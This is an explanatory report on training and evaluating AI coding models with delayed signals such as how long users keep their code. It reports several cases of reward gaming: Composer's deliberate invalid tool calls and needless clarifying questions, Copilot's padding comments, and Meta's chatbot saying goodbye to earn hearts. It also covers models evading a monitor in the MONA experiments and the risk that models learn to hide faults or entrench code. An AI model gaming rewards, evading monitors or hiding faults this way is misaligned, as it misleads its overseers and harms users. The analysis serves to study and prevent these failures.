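A company can learn which of several models is best by giving each some of the work, but every task that goes to a worse model has a cost. Researchers study this as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. They measure the cost as *regret*:

regret = total reward from the best single option − total reward from the options chosen

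If people would have kept 800 contributions had the best model done all 1,000 tasks, but they kept 770 from the company's mixture of models, the regret is 30 contributions.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the effect of delay depends on how the results behave. In a *stochastic* problem, each option's results come from a fixed distribution, like rolls of a loaded die. In an *adversarial* problem, the results can follow any pattern, as if an opponent had chosen them. If G is the largest number of results outstanding at once, the limits on expected regret are roughly:

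stochastic: regret without delay + the sum over options of (gap × G for that option)

adversarial: (G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

Here the gap is how much worse an option is than the best one, n is the number of tasks, and f(n) is the limit on regret when there is no delay.

Suppose a company handles 1,000 tasks a day, waits 90 days for each result and is choosing between two models whose retention rates differ by 5 percentage points. Up to 90,000 results are outstanding at once. If the problem is stochastic, the delay adds at most 0.05 × 90,000 = 4,500 lost contributions, as many as the company would lose by giving the worse model every task for 90 days. This loss occurs only once, however long the company uses the better model.

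The adversarial case is much worse. If the limit without delay is √n, it is about 604 contributions over a year of 365,000 tasks. The delay raises it to about 181,000, or half of the year's work, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

The difference comes from the two algorithms that Joulani and colleagues use. For adversarial problems, they run many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. Each copy makes one choice and then waits for the result, and if every copy is waiting, the program starts a new one. The example would need about 90,000 copies, each making only about four choices a year and learning nothing from the others. For stochastic problems, one copy is enough because the order of the results doesn't matter. The program stores each option's results in a queue and uses them when the learning algorithm needs them. If the algorithm needs a result and that option's queue is empty,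 the program keeps choosing the option until a result arrives.

A company choosing between models falls between the two cases, because its users and their projects change but the users aren't trying to defeat it. Joulani and colleagues also note that they can rule out a better algorithm only when the learner sees what every option would have earned. These limits are therefore a guide to the kind of damage delay does and should not be read as forecasts.

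### When bad news arrives first

The stochastic result assumes that the delay is independent of the outcome, which is false for durable acceptance. A removal on day 5 is known on day 5, but nobody can confirm a success until the 90-day waiting period ends. A learner that updates as soon as it gets a verdict would receive only removals for the first 90 days. A developer can avoid this by holding back every verdict until day 90, which makes all the delays equal, or by using the delay model to give surviving work partial credit.

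People may also find one model's faults sooner than another's. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) studies learners that see a zero both when an option has earned nothing and when its reward is late, with delays that differ between options. Suppose people eventually remove 30% of the work from each of two models, but removals take 10 days on average for Model A and 40 for Model B. After two weeks, people have removed 22.6% of A's work and 8.9% of B's. A learner that judged the models then would send more tasks to B, even though A is arguably better because its faults are easier to find.

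A developer could instead use survival time itself as the reward, so that a contribution still present on day 60 has already earned at least 60 days. Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Delay as Payoff in MAB*, study problems in which the payoff is the length of the delay. When longer delays are better, the extra regret depends on the second-largest average delay among the options rather than the longest possible delay. They found a larger improvement when shorter delays are better, as with network traffic. That makes sense because results from good options then arrive quickly, whereas with survival the best options' results arrive last. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) extends the idea to options described by a set of features. But using survival time as a reward also creates an incentive to hide faults for longer.

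### Who gets the credit

Even when a verdict arrives, it may be unclear whose work it applies to. Suppose an agent writes a function, a review tool suggests a change, a programmer rewrites two lines, and a second agent moves the function to another file. On day 50, a colleague deletes the function. Line tracking can show who wrote each line but not whose decision led to the deletion.

The simplest solution is a fixed rule. Advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked. Criteo, an advertising company, reports that its bidding improved when it replaced this rule with a simple model of how much each advertisement had contributed. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a different rule, which Spotify, the audio streaming service, uses for podcast recommendations. If a user clicks on a recommendation and starts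 listening, the recommendation gets credit for that user's listening to the show over the next 60 days. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but if the user ignores the recommendation and finds the show by searching a week later, the recommendation gets no credit, even if it gave the user the idea.

A company can do better by switching its tools on and off at random. Suppose it tests a new model and a new review tool in every combination, and measures how much work people keep for 90 days:

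| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the review tool | 60% | 70% |
| With the review tool | 65% | 85% |

The model and the tool together add 25 points, more than the 10 and 5 they add separately. The *Shapley value* is one way to divide the gain. It averages what each adds over every order of introducing them. The model adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so it gets 15. The tool adds 5 or 15, so it gets 10. With ten tools there would be 1,024 combinations, so a company would have to test a sample of them or group the tools.

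The same difficulty arises within a single task. An agent may take 200 steps to complete a pull request, and the company gets one verdict on the result. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training makes every step of a failed attempt less likely, even if 199 of the 200 were fine. These unfair penalties average out over enough attempts, but that could take a very long time when each verdict arrives after 90 days.

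Developers can reduce this noise by comparing each result with the result they would expect for that kind of task in that project. They can also train a second model to predict, after every step, how likely people are to keep the work, and credit each step with the change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 80% after the agent reads the code, 82% after it writes a test and 60% after it copies a function it could have reused. Writing the test then gets a reward of 2 points, and the copying gets a penalty of 22. These scores are only as good as the predictions, though, and the second model learns to make them from work that people judged months earlier.

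### Verdicts on an older model

Cursor has said it produces a new checkpoint, or saved version of a model, every five hours. At that pace, a 90-day verdict would be about a model 432 checkpoints behind the current one. The current model might no longer make the mistake that led someone to remove the work, or it might make new ones.

*Off-policy correction* reweights old results to estimate how the new model would have done. Each old answer gets the weight

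w = probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the old model

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers:

| | Old model's probability | New model's probability | Weight | Kept for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20% | 60% | 3 | 90% |
| Answer B | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 50% |

People kept 58% of the old model's answers. The weighted average is 0.2 × 3 × 90% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 50% = 74%, which is the share of the new model's answers people would keep if their judgments stayed the same.

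Long answers make these weights erratic. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the change of model makes each token either 5% more or 5% less likely, with equal chances and independently of the others. The ratio for one token averages 1, but its square averages 1.0025, and over T tokens the average square grows to 1.0025^T. A few answers then get enormous weights and the rest hardly count. Dividing the number of old answers by this average square gives a rough measure of how many useful ones remain:

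| Length of each answer | What 1,000 old answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 779 answers |
| 1,000 tokens | 82 answers |
| 4,000 tokens | Less than one answer |

An agent's work on a pull request can be many thousands of tokens long, and 432 updates could change the probabilities by far more than 5%.

Developers can cap the weights, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate towards the old model. PPO similarly limits how much training can gain from changing an answer's probability, but it normally uses answers from a very recent version of the model. No weight can help with an answer that the old model never gave.

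It may be more practical to use old verdicts to train a reward model. It learns what kind of work people keep, so its lessons can outlast the model that did the work. A developer can then use off-policy correction only to fix the reward model's errors:

estimate = average predicted reward for the new model + average of w × (actual reward − predicted reward) over old answers

In the example, suppose the reward model predicts 80% for Answer A and the correct 50% for Answer B. The first term is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. The second is 0.2 × 3 × 10% = 6%, so the total is 74%. Large weights do less harm here because they multiply an error of 10 points instead of the full reward.

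A long experiment only partly avoids the problem if the company keeps changing the product during it. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They note that many long experiments measure a sequence of changes, and that an algorithm can also change by itself as it learns from new data. To measure one version over 90 days, a company would have to freeze it for some randomly chosen users, who would miss three months of improvements.

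### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. For retention at 180 days, the simplest one is retention at seven days. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates, using a current experiment and a set of older records. For a company testing a new coding model, it would work like this:

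1. Take older contributions whose fate at day 180 is known, and train a model to predict it from early measurements, such as whether people kept the work for a week and whether the user complained.
2. Give randomly chosen users the new model and the rest the old one, and collect the same early measurements.
3. Use the prediction from step 1 for every contribution in the experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
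4. Subtract the average index in the old model's group from the average in the new model's group.

If the prediction is linear, the last two steps reduce to multiplying each early effect by its coefficient and adding the results. Suppose surviving one week adds 0.5 to the predicted chance of lasting 180 days, and a complaint subtracts 0.2. A new model that raises one-week retention by 4 percentage points and reduces complaints by 5 points should raise 180-day retention by 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 points.

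Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term employment results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early results predict later ones. Their estimate from six quarters of data came close to the programme's actual effect over nine years. Its standard error was also 35% smaller than that of an estimate based on the real long-term outcome, because the predictions leave out changes in employment that the early data cannot predict.

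The method gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness* means that nothing relevant differs between the groups at the start, once the analysis accounts for known differences. Random assignment takes care of this.
- *Surrogacy* means that the new model affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. It fails if the model writes code that looks fine for a week but is hard to extend.
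- *Comparability* means that the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the old records and in the experiment. It fails if programmers used to read AI code carefully and now let most of it through.

Nobody can check surrogacy from these two datasets alone, because no contribution in them has both a known model and a known late outcome. If it fails, the index can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In the following invented case, people remove more of the new model's code after the first week:

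| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept for 7 days | 85% | 90% |
| Predicted share of those still there at day 180 | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted retention at day 180 | 68% | 72% |
| Actual share of those still there at day 180 | 80% | 65% |
| Actual retention at day 180 | 68% | 58.5% |

Hidden causes can also bias the index, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses. A well-run project may keep more code for both a week and six months, without one causing the other. The index would then overstate the benefit of getting more code through the first week.

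### How often surrogates mislead

Online platforms have more published experience with surrogates than AI companies do. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly agreed that an effect seldom changes direction over time, and that it is hard to find a better surrogate than an early measurement of the outcome. They cite 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. They also preferred simple surrogates, because a team that can't explain why an index moved will stop trusting it.

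*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives some support for combining several surrogates. After the first month, estimates from its surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to compare the index with the true outcome as guides for targeting.

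One of the exceptions the workshop listed is a change in quality, which is worrying for AI work. Facebook stopped using some quality signals, such as those against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active overall. YouTube did the reverse and demoted videos it classified as "trashy". Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. A coding model that writes fewer, better suggestions could show the same pattern. Effects on merged code can also appear late, as the gap between agent and human lines did in *Will It Survive?*.

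A surrogate can also stop working once a company tries to improve it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform starts notifying everyone every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise but will no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60. For similar reasons, the experts thought that surrogates work well only for experiments of the same type. A company should not use an index built from code completions to judge agents without a new test.

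Learning a surrogate from past experiments is safer than learning it from ordinary records, because random assignment removes the hidden causes. But few companies have enough long experiments, and comparing early and late effects measured on the same users gives a biased result. If one group happens to get the more stable projects, its early and late retention will both look high, and the two will seem related even if the tested change did nothing. A company can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Even a few long experiments are enough to check an existing surrogate, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing fully replaces long experiments.

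### Spotify's test

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, and measures this by the number of days a user listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Its earlier system learned only from complete 60-day records, so it had no data specific to a show released last month. Zhang and colleagues added *progressive feedback*, their term for updating the forecast of listening days daily as more of each user's record comes in.

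They first used older shows to learn how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day. For a new show, the program starts with a forecast based on those older shows and adjusts it as data arrive. It also tracks how uncertain the forecast is, so it doesn't treat a few enthusiastic listeners on the second day as conclusive.

In simulations with real listening records for 200 shows, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of learning:

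| What the program learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether users returned the day after discovering the show | Regret kept growing |
| Complete 60-day records only | About as bad until day 60, then improved |
| Progressive feedback | Only slightly worse than seeing all 60 days at once |

When one of the 60 available shows was replaced every day, waiting for complete records never helped, because each show left at about the time its results arrived. Progressive feedback had less than half the regret of either alternative. A company that replaces its models every few weeks is in a similar position.

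The advantage depended on data from the older shows. When the starting forecast was uninformative, progressive feedback did about as badly as waiting. A company with no record of what happens to AI contributions over 90 days could not expect the same benefit.

Spotify then ran a live test over two months in a system that serves hundreds of millions of users. It ranked each show by

chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening if they do

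and used progressive feedback only for the second factor. Among recently released shows, users tried nearly 30% more per recommendation seen, and the days and minutes they spent listening over 60 days rose by more than 50%. Across all shows, days of listening per recommendation rose by 7%, although users tried slightly fewer shows. The live system did not deliberately experiment with uncertain shows, so the test supports the forecasting method more than the full bandit algorithm.

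A coding tool could rank suggestions in the same way, by multiplying the chance that a programmer accepts a suggestion by the amount of it expected to remain after 90 days. But code can stay in a program because nobody has looked at it, whereas people decide to return to a podcast, so a lack of early edits is likely to be weaker evidence than early listening. A language model trained on the forecast can also learn to exploit its errors, while a podcast doesn't change in response to it.

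### Choosing a method

All these methods depend on records that a company can't reconstruct later. For each contribution, it should save the date, the model version, the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, the other tools involved and every later change. It can then choose according to the difficulty it has:

| Difficulty | Method to try | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recent work has had little time to be removed | Delay model, with a delay distribution that allows early removals to come faster | The new model's faults take longer to find than the old one's |
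| Removals arrive before successes | Hold all verdicts until the waiting period ends, or give surviving work partial credit | The wait is longer than the model's time in use |
| Results come too slowly to compare many models | Test models at the same time, and use a bandit algorithm that allows for delay | Users or projects change quickly |
| Several tools or people shaped the work | Switch tools on and off at random and divide the gain | There are too many combinations to test |
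| One verdict covers a long task | Predict retention after each step and credit the changes | The predictions come from a different kind of work |
| The model has changed a little | Off-policy correction with capped weights | Answers are long |
| The model has changed a lot | Train a reward model on the old verdicts, and check it on new work | The new model writes things that the old one never did |
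| The decision can't wait for the outcome | Early retention, or a surrogate index if there are good records | The change affects quality in ways that appear only later |

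## Training a model on what users keep

The companies that have described training on users' behaviour reward their models mainly for what users do within seconds or hours, and use retention mostly to check the result. None has published a system that rewards a model for work that lasts 90 days, but their experience shows what can go wrong when a model is rewarded for people's reactions to its work.

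### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor's Tab model suggests code as people type. In 2025 Cursor introduced a version that learned from whether they accepted or rejected each suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) puts Tab's traffic at over 400 million requests a day and describes an attempt to reproduce the method. (RLinf is a software framework for reinforcement learning.)

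In this reproduction, the editor reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user does something else or lets ten seconds pass. A programmer who is interrupted for ten seconds therefore counts as rejecting the suggestion. These reports serve directly as the reward, without a reward model to predict them. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, but a user sees only one suggestion at a time, so the RLinf team used a form of PPO that learns from single results.

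The team had too few users for a real test, so a language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, while a related model about twenty times its size scored 6.5. An AI judge seems to have supplied both the reward and the final score, so the result does not show that programmers would accept more of the suggestions, let alone keep them.

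A reward for acceptance can also teach a model when to suggest nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 1 point, a rejected one loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model scores higher by suggesting nothing whenever p is below 50%. This reward suits code completion, where a missing suggestion means a little more typing for the programmer. It works less well for an agent, because the user has asked the agent to do something.

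### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's own model for agents, which edit files and run commands to complete a task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training it in simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice. But a simulated session lacks the person giving the instructions, who is much harder to imitate than the computer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor also trains the model on real users' responses:

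1. Cursor releases a checkpoint of the model and records how users respond to its work.
2. Its software converts these interactions, which run to billions of tokens, into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to change the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions. One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
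5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback is about the model that Cursor is updating. This avoids most of the trouble with off-policy data. The rewards are still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of them to make progress.

| | Tab, 2025 | Composer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user judges | One suggestion | An agent's edits and replies |
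| Feedback | Acceptance or rejection | Several kinds of response, not fully listed |
| Usual delay | Seconds | Up to an hour |
| How the model can avoid a risk | Show nothing | Ask a question, or fail to act |

In a live test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The shorter delay may itself have prevented some complaints.

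Cursor does not report how long an edit had to stay in the code to count as persisting, the margins of error, or the signals in the reward and their weights. If a cycle takes five hours and uses feedback on the current checkpoint, the reward can't depend on whether code lasts for weeks. The persistence figure might cover a longer period than the reward, in which case training on quick reactions improved a later outcome. But if the figure covers a short period and Cursor rewarded persistence over that same period, the gain shows only that training increased something it rewarded.

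Cursor's team has considered a wider range of signals. In a discussion summarised by ZenML, which makes tools for machine-learning teams, they mention whether accepted code "sticks around", whether users switch to another model and whether they leave Cursor. They also discuss a reward model with access to what the user did after receiving a suggestion. Heule and Katz describe using the Keep Rate to compare versions of the software around the model, but do not mention using it as a training reward.

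SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had acquired Cursor by July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build. The two companies trained Grok 4.5 together, and Cursor says they used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents. A model can learn from such records without being rewarded for work that people keep.

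### Learning from what people wrote instead

Labeling work "removed" doesn't record what the user replaced it with. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to use these replacements. A developer can train the model to write the edited version, or to prefer it to the original. If a programmer changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, either method trains the model toward the value the programmer wanted, while a low retention score indicates only that something was wrong.

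But *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' edits to AI-drafted medical notes, warns against treating every edit as a correction the model should learn. For example, a doctor might add something the patient said in the corridor, which isn't in the recording. Training a model to produce that sentence from the recording would teach it to make things up.

### How Composer avoided its penalties

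Jackson and colleagues report two ways Composer learned to get higher rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the instructions an agent gives to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw out any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the model fails nine times in ten on some kind of task. A genuine attempt averages −0.8 points, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Training doesn't penalize broken calls, so they become a growing share of what the model does on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

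The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some requests need clarifying, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was editing less often, and Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline. Cursor says the editing rate would otherwise have fallen steeply, but it has not published the new formula for the reward.

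An invented reward shows how this happens. A kept edit earns 1 point, a removed edit loses 1, and a question earns 0:

| Type of request | Chance that the user keeps the edit | Average reward for editing | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Moderate | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Hard | 30% | −0.4 | 0 |

With 100 requests of each type, a model that always edits earns 60 points, and users keep 180 of its 300 edits. If it asks questions on all the hard requests instead, it earns 100 points and its retention rate rises from 60% to 75%. But users keep only 150 edits and have 100 questions to answer. With a penalty of 10 points for each removed edit, even an easy edit averages −0.1 points, so the model scores highest by never editing.

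### Extra comments from Copilot

GitHub rewarded its completion model for writing valid code in the project's style, staying relevant to the surrounding code, and saving the programmer work. This reward did not come directly from users. An early version of the model favoured long completions and added too many comments. GitHub doesn't say why, but comments are an easy way to lengthen a suggestion because they can't stop the code from running. GitHub then added penalties for unnecessary commentary.

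GitHub compared models by retained characters in live tests, but does not list them among the criteria for the reward.

GitHub had a different reason to use reinforcement learning for the model that suggests edits elsewhere in a file. Training on examples of good suggestions had not explicitly taught the model what makes a suggestion bad. GitHub built an automatic grader to score the model's attempts, which also let GitHub train the model on unlabelled code. A record of removed suggestions could provide similar information, if people removed them because they were bad.

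### What optimising for hearts did at Meta

Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because such reactions correlated with a slower signal, whether users were still active in their second week. They also wanted a reaction that was clearly positive or negative and common enough to train on.

The reward model that predicted hearts looked excellent before anyone trained against it. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a chat model with different weights on predicted hearts and tried each on at least a million prompts:

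| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The reward model tended to penalize appropriate refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

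So a reward model can predict people's reactions to ordinary models very accurately and still be a poor target for training. None of the ten earlier versions had been trained on predicted hearts, so the correlation could not show how that training would change a model's behavior. An early sign that code will survive 90 days could fail in the same way if models were trained on it.

The study also does not show that more hearts caused more people to return. The link between hearts and second-week activity came from comparing users. Han and colleagues leave training on retention itself to future work and caution that very long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a particular response. A chatbot that ends conversations early might give people less reason to return.

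### Work that is hard to notice or remove

A developer could avoid some of these problems by rewarding real survival over a long period instead of a quick reaction. But that could reward a model for making bad work hard to find or hard to remove. To see why, ignore removals that have nothing to do with faults. The chance that a contribution survives is then

survival = 1 − f × n × r

where f is the chance that it has a serious fault, n is the chance that somebody notices the fault, and r is the chance that they then remove the work. Halving any of the three has the same effect on the reward:

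| | Faulty (f) | Noticed (n) | Removed once noticed (r) | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 80% | 90% | 85.6% |
| Fewer faults | 10% | 80% | 90% | 92.8% |
| Faults harder to notice | 20% | 40% | 90% | 92.8% |
| Work harder to remove | 20% | 80% | 45% | 92.8% |

Only the second row describes an improvement for users. A coding agent could produce the result in the third row by writing code that hides errors, so that a program reports a wrong total instead of crashing. It could produce the result in the fourth by making many other files depend on a bad function. Neither has to be deliberate. If tangled code happens to last longer, training on survival will make it more common.

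A model rewarded for how long people keep its work could learn to make that work hard to remove. This is an inference from how the reward works, and the reward hacks that Cursor, GitHub and Meta have reported do not include it. The closest observed case is the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained to win approval wrote programs that were harder for people to check. Those programs had to pass an inspection of a few minutes, and nobody measured whether they would have been harder to remove later.

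A model may not learn quickly to make its code hard to remove. Training can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time, and a single verdict after 90 days gives little information about which of an agent's many steps helped. Some maintainers also delete tangled code sooner because it annoys them. If survival is measured after only an hour, a model gains little by making code hard to remove. The incentive grows with the waiting period, but a longer wait also makes survival better evidence of quality.

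Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacks are harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. This fairly describes a model that keeps asking needless questions, but not a fault that users never notice.

### Limiting what a model can plan for

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such strategies when they take more than one step. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA train a model to maximise different totals at each step:

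ordinary: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing its results. A model can still learn to make long-term plans, because the overseer can approve of a step they expect to help next week. But the model gets no reward for a plan whose benefit the overseer can't foresee.

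Suppose an agent writes a poor function and, in the next step, makes ten files depend on it. If the function survives, ordinary training on survival will reward both steps. Under MONA, the second step earns a reward only if the overseer thinks the new dependencies are a good idea.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested the method in three small settings. In one, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model received the same scores for each step, but it was no longer rewarded for writing tests that made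 the program easier to write. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs were better. The setting was quite artificial, because the researchers had instructed the model to start as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not penalise this. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without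 that information.

The remaining setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after one box, but an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. Agents that planned over more steps were more likely to block it. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task at all. Even with quite poor estimates, though, agents at some planning lengths did the task well without blocking the camera.

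A model trained with MONA will generally earn less of the measured reward, and some of the lost reward may reflect real improvement. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a brilliant move in a 2016 Go match that experts first took for a mistake and that an overseer would probably not have approved. In early 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use and advised improving monitoring first.

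MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming setting, a model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The model also still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. Developers can make the steps smaller so the overseer has less to check each time, but a single confusing function can be hard to remove even if no later step makes it harder.

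### Foresight or hindsight

The RLHS experiments showed that people may approve of advice based on a false claim if they judge it before seeing the outcome. MONA has the same weakness because its overseer never sees the outcome. Judging in hindsight corrects the error but gives the model an incentive to influence the outcome that people will see.

| Situation | Reward based on later outcomes | MONA |
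|---|---|---|
| A false claim that users later discover | Penalises it | Rewards it if the overseer believes it |
| A bug that nobody could have foreseen | Penalises it once someone finds and removes it | Does not penalise it |
| Several steps that together make bad code hard to remove | Rewards them if the code survives | Gives no reward for their combined effect |
| A good plan that the overseer doesn't understand | Rewards it | Gives it no credit |

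Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS. They regard flattery and false claims as single-step problems that they expect other oversight methods can handle. For future systems much more capable than people, they think combining foresight with those methods will be safer than hindsight.

A further version of the loan experiment supports this. A frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the result of its decision was used as the approval for the summary. The model in training once again learned to convey nationality through its tone, although it was optimising only one step. An approval score based on whether code actually survived would probably have the same defect.

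That experiment shows that outcome-based approval can fail when the outcome measure rewards something the developer does not want. It doesn't show that foresight is better in general. Hindsight is probably more useful for a two-line completion, because there is little opportunity for a long-term scheme and a user's later change may reveal a mistake that an overseer missed. The danger MONA addresses is more serious with an agent that works on a project for weeks and can change its tests, its documentation and the code that depends on its work.

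A developer could use late verdicts to train the model's reviewers instead of the model. Reviewers could study which past changes caused trouble and then judge new ones without waiting. They should assess whether a change is good, not predict whether the code will still be there in 90 days. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a prediction market in the loan setting might factor in the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. Similarly, a skilled forecaster of survival would give a high score to code that nobody will dare to remove.

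### Safeguards

Using several signals helps if they can fail for different reasons. Acceptance, retention and a lack of complaints can all look good when nobody has noticed a fault, so a developer also needs a measure that doesn't depend on users noticing, such as new tests or an independent review. The developer should keep at least one measure out of the reward and use it to check the others.

If a reward adds scores for helpfulness and hearts, enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest requiring a high helpfulness score before hearts count. A coding company could similarly give credit for survival only to code that passes its tests and a security check.

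Audits should look for changes in behaviour that raise the reward. Simple counts of the model's edits, failed tool calls, added comments and goodbyes would have revealed most of the observed cases. Cursor also saw Composer 2 start to leave long reasoning in code comments or use only the command line, and added rewards for better behaviour when needed. Other cases require someone to read the work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools.

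A company could check for entrenchment by asking engineers to replace a random sample of the code that had survived. If code from newer versions of the model took longer to replace but was no better, training on survival would be rewarding code for being hard to replace.

The measure also has to account for requests where the model makes no edit. A company should report kept edits per request, alongside the share of edits that users keep. In training, it can subtract a small penalty for each question and then score the question by how the task turns out. In the invented example, suppose the model loses 0.1 points for asking a question, and the answer raises the chance of a successful edit on a hard request from 30% to 80%. Asking first averages 0.5 points, compared with −0.4 for editing straight away. On an easy request, where the question doesn't help, asking averages 0.7 and editing 0.8.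 This rewards the model for asking only when the answer is useful. Cursor also tests for the opposite fault, editing code when the user only wanted an answer.

Finally, a developer can limit how many steps ahead the model is trained to optimise. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, in which the model optimises over a fixed number of steps and relies on the overseer's approval for anything later. For a coding agent, the limit might be the end of the current task. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer before users respond, so that users will judge a complete result each time. That should make the feedback more informative, but it also means training can reward a bad strategy over more steps.

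Whether users keep a model's work for 90 days can still help a company decide which version to release. Choosing among a few versions may favour one that scores well without being better, but that risk is much smaller than with thousands of training updates that all push towards higher survival. Until someone has tested whether models learn to make their work hard to remove, using long-term survival to choose a release is safer than using it as the training reward.

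## Using later reverts to direct human review

A company can use past removals to decide which new contributions people should check first, without using those removals to train the contributing model or rewarding it when its work survives. Wikipedia's volunteers have chosen which edits to check this way for years, mostly for edits by other people.

People edit the English Wikipedia about 142,000 times a day. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) puts the total for all languages at about 290,000 a day. Patrollers, the volunteers who check new edits, would need 483 hours every day to check them all at ten edits a minute. If a model could safely rule out 90% of the edits, they would need about 48 hours.

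ORES is a Wikimedia Foundation service that estimates the probability that each new edit is damaging. Patrollers and the volunteers who program their tools decide what to do with this score, since ORES doesn't remove edits itself.

### Reverts or labels as training data

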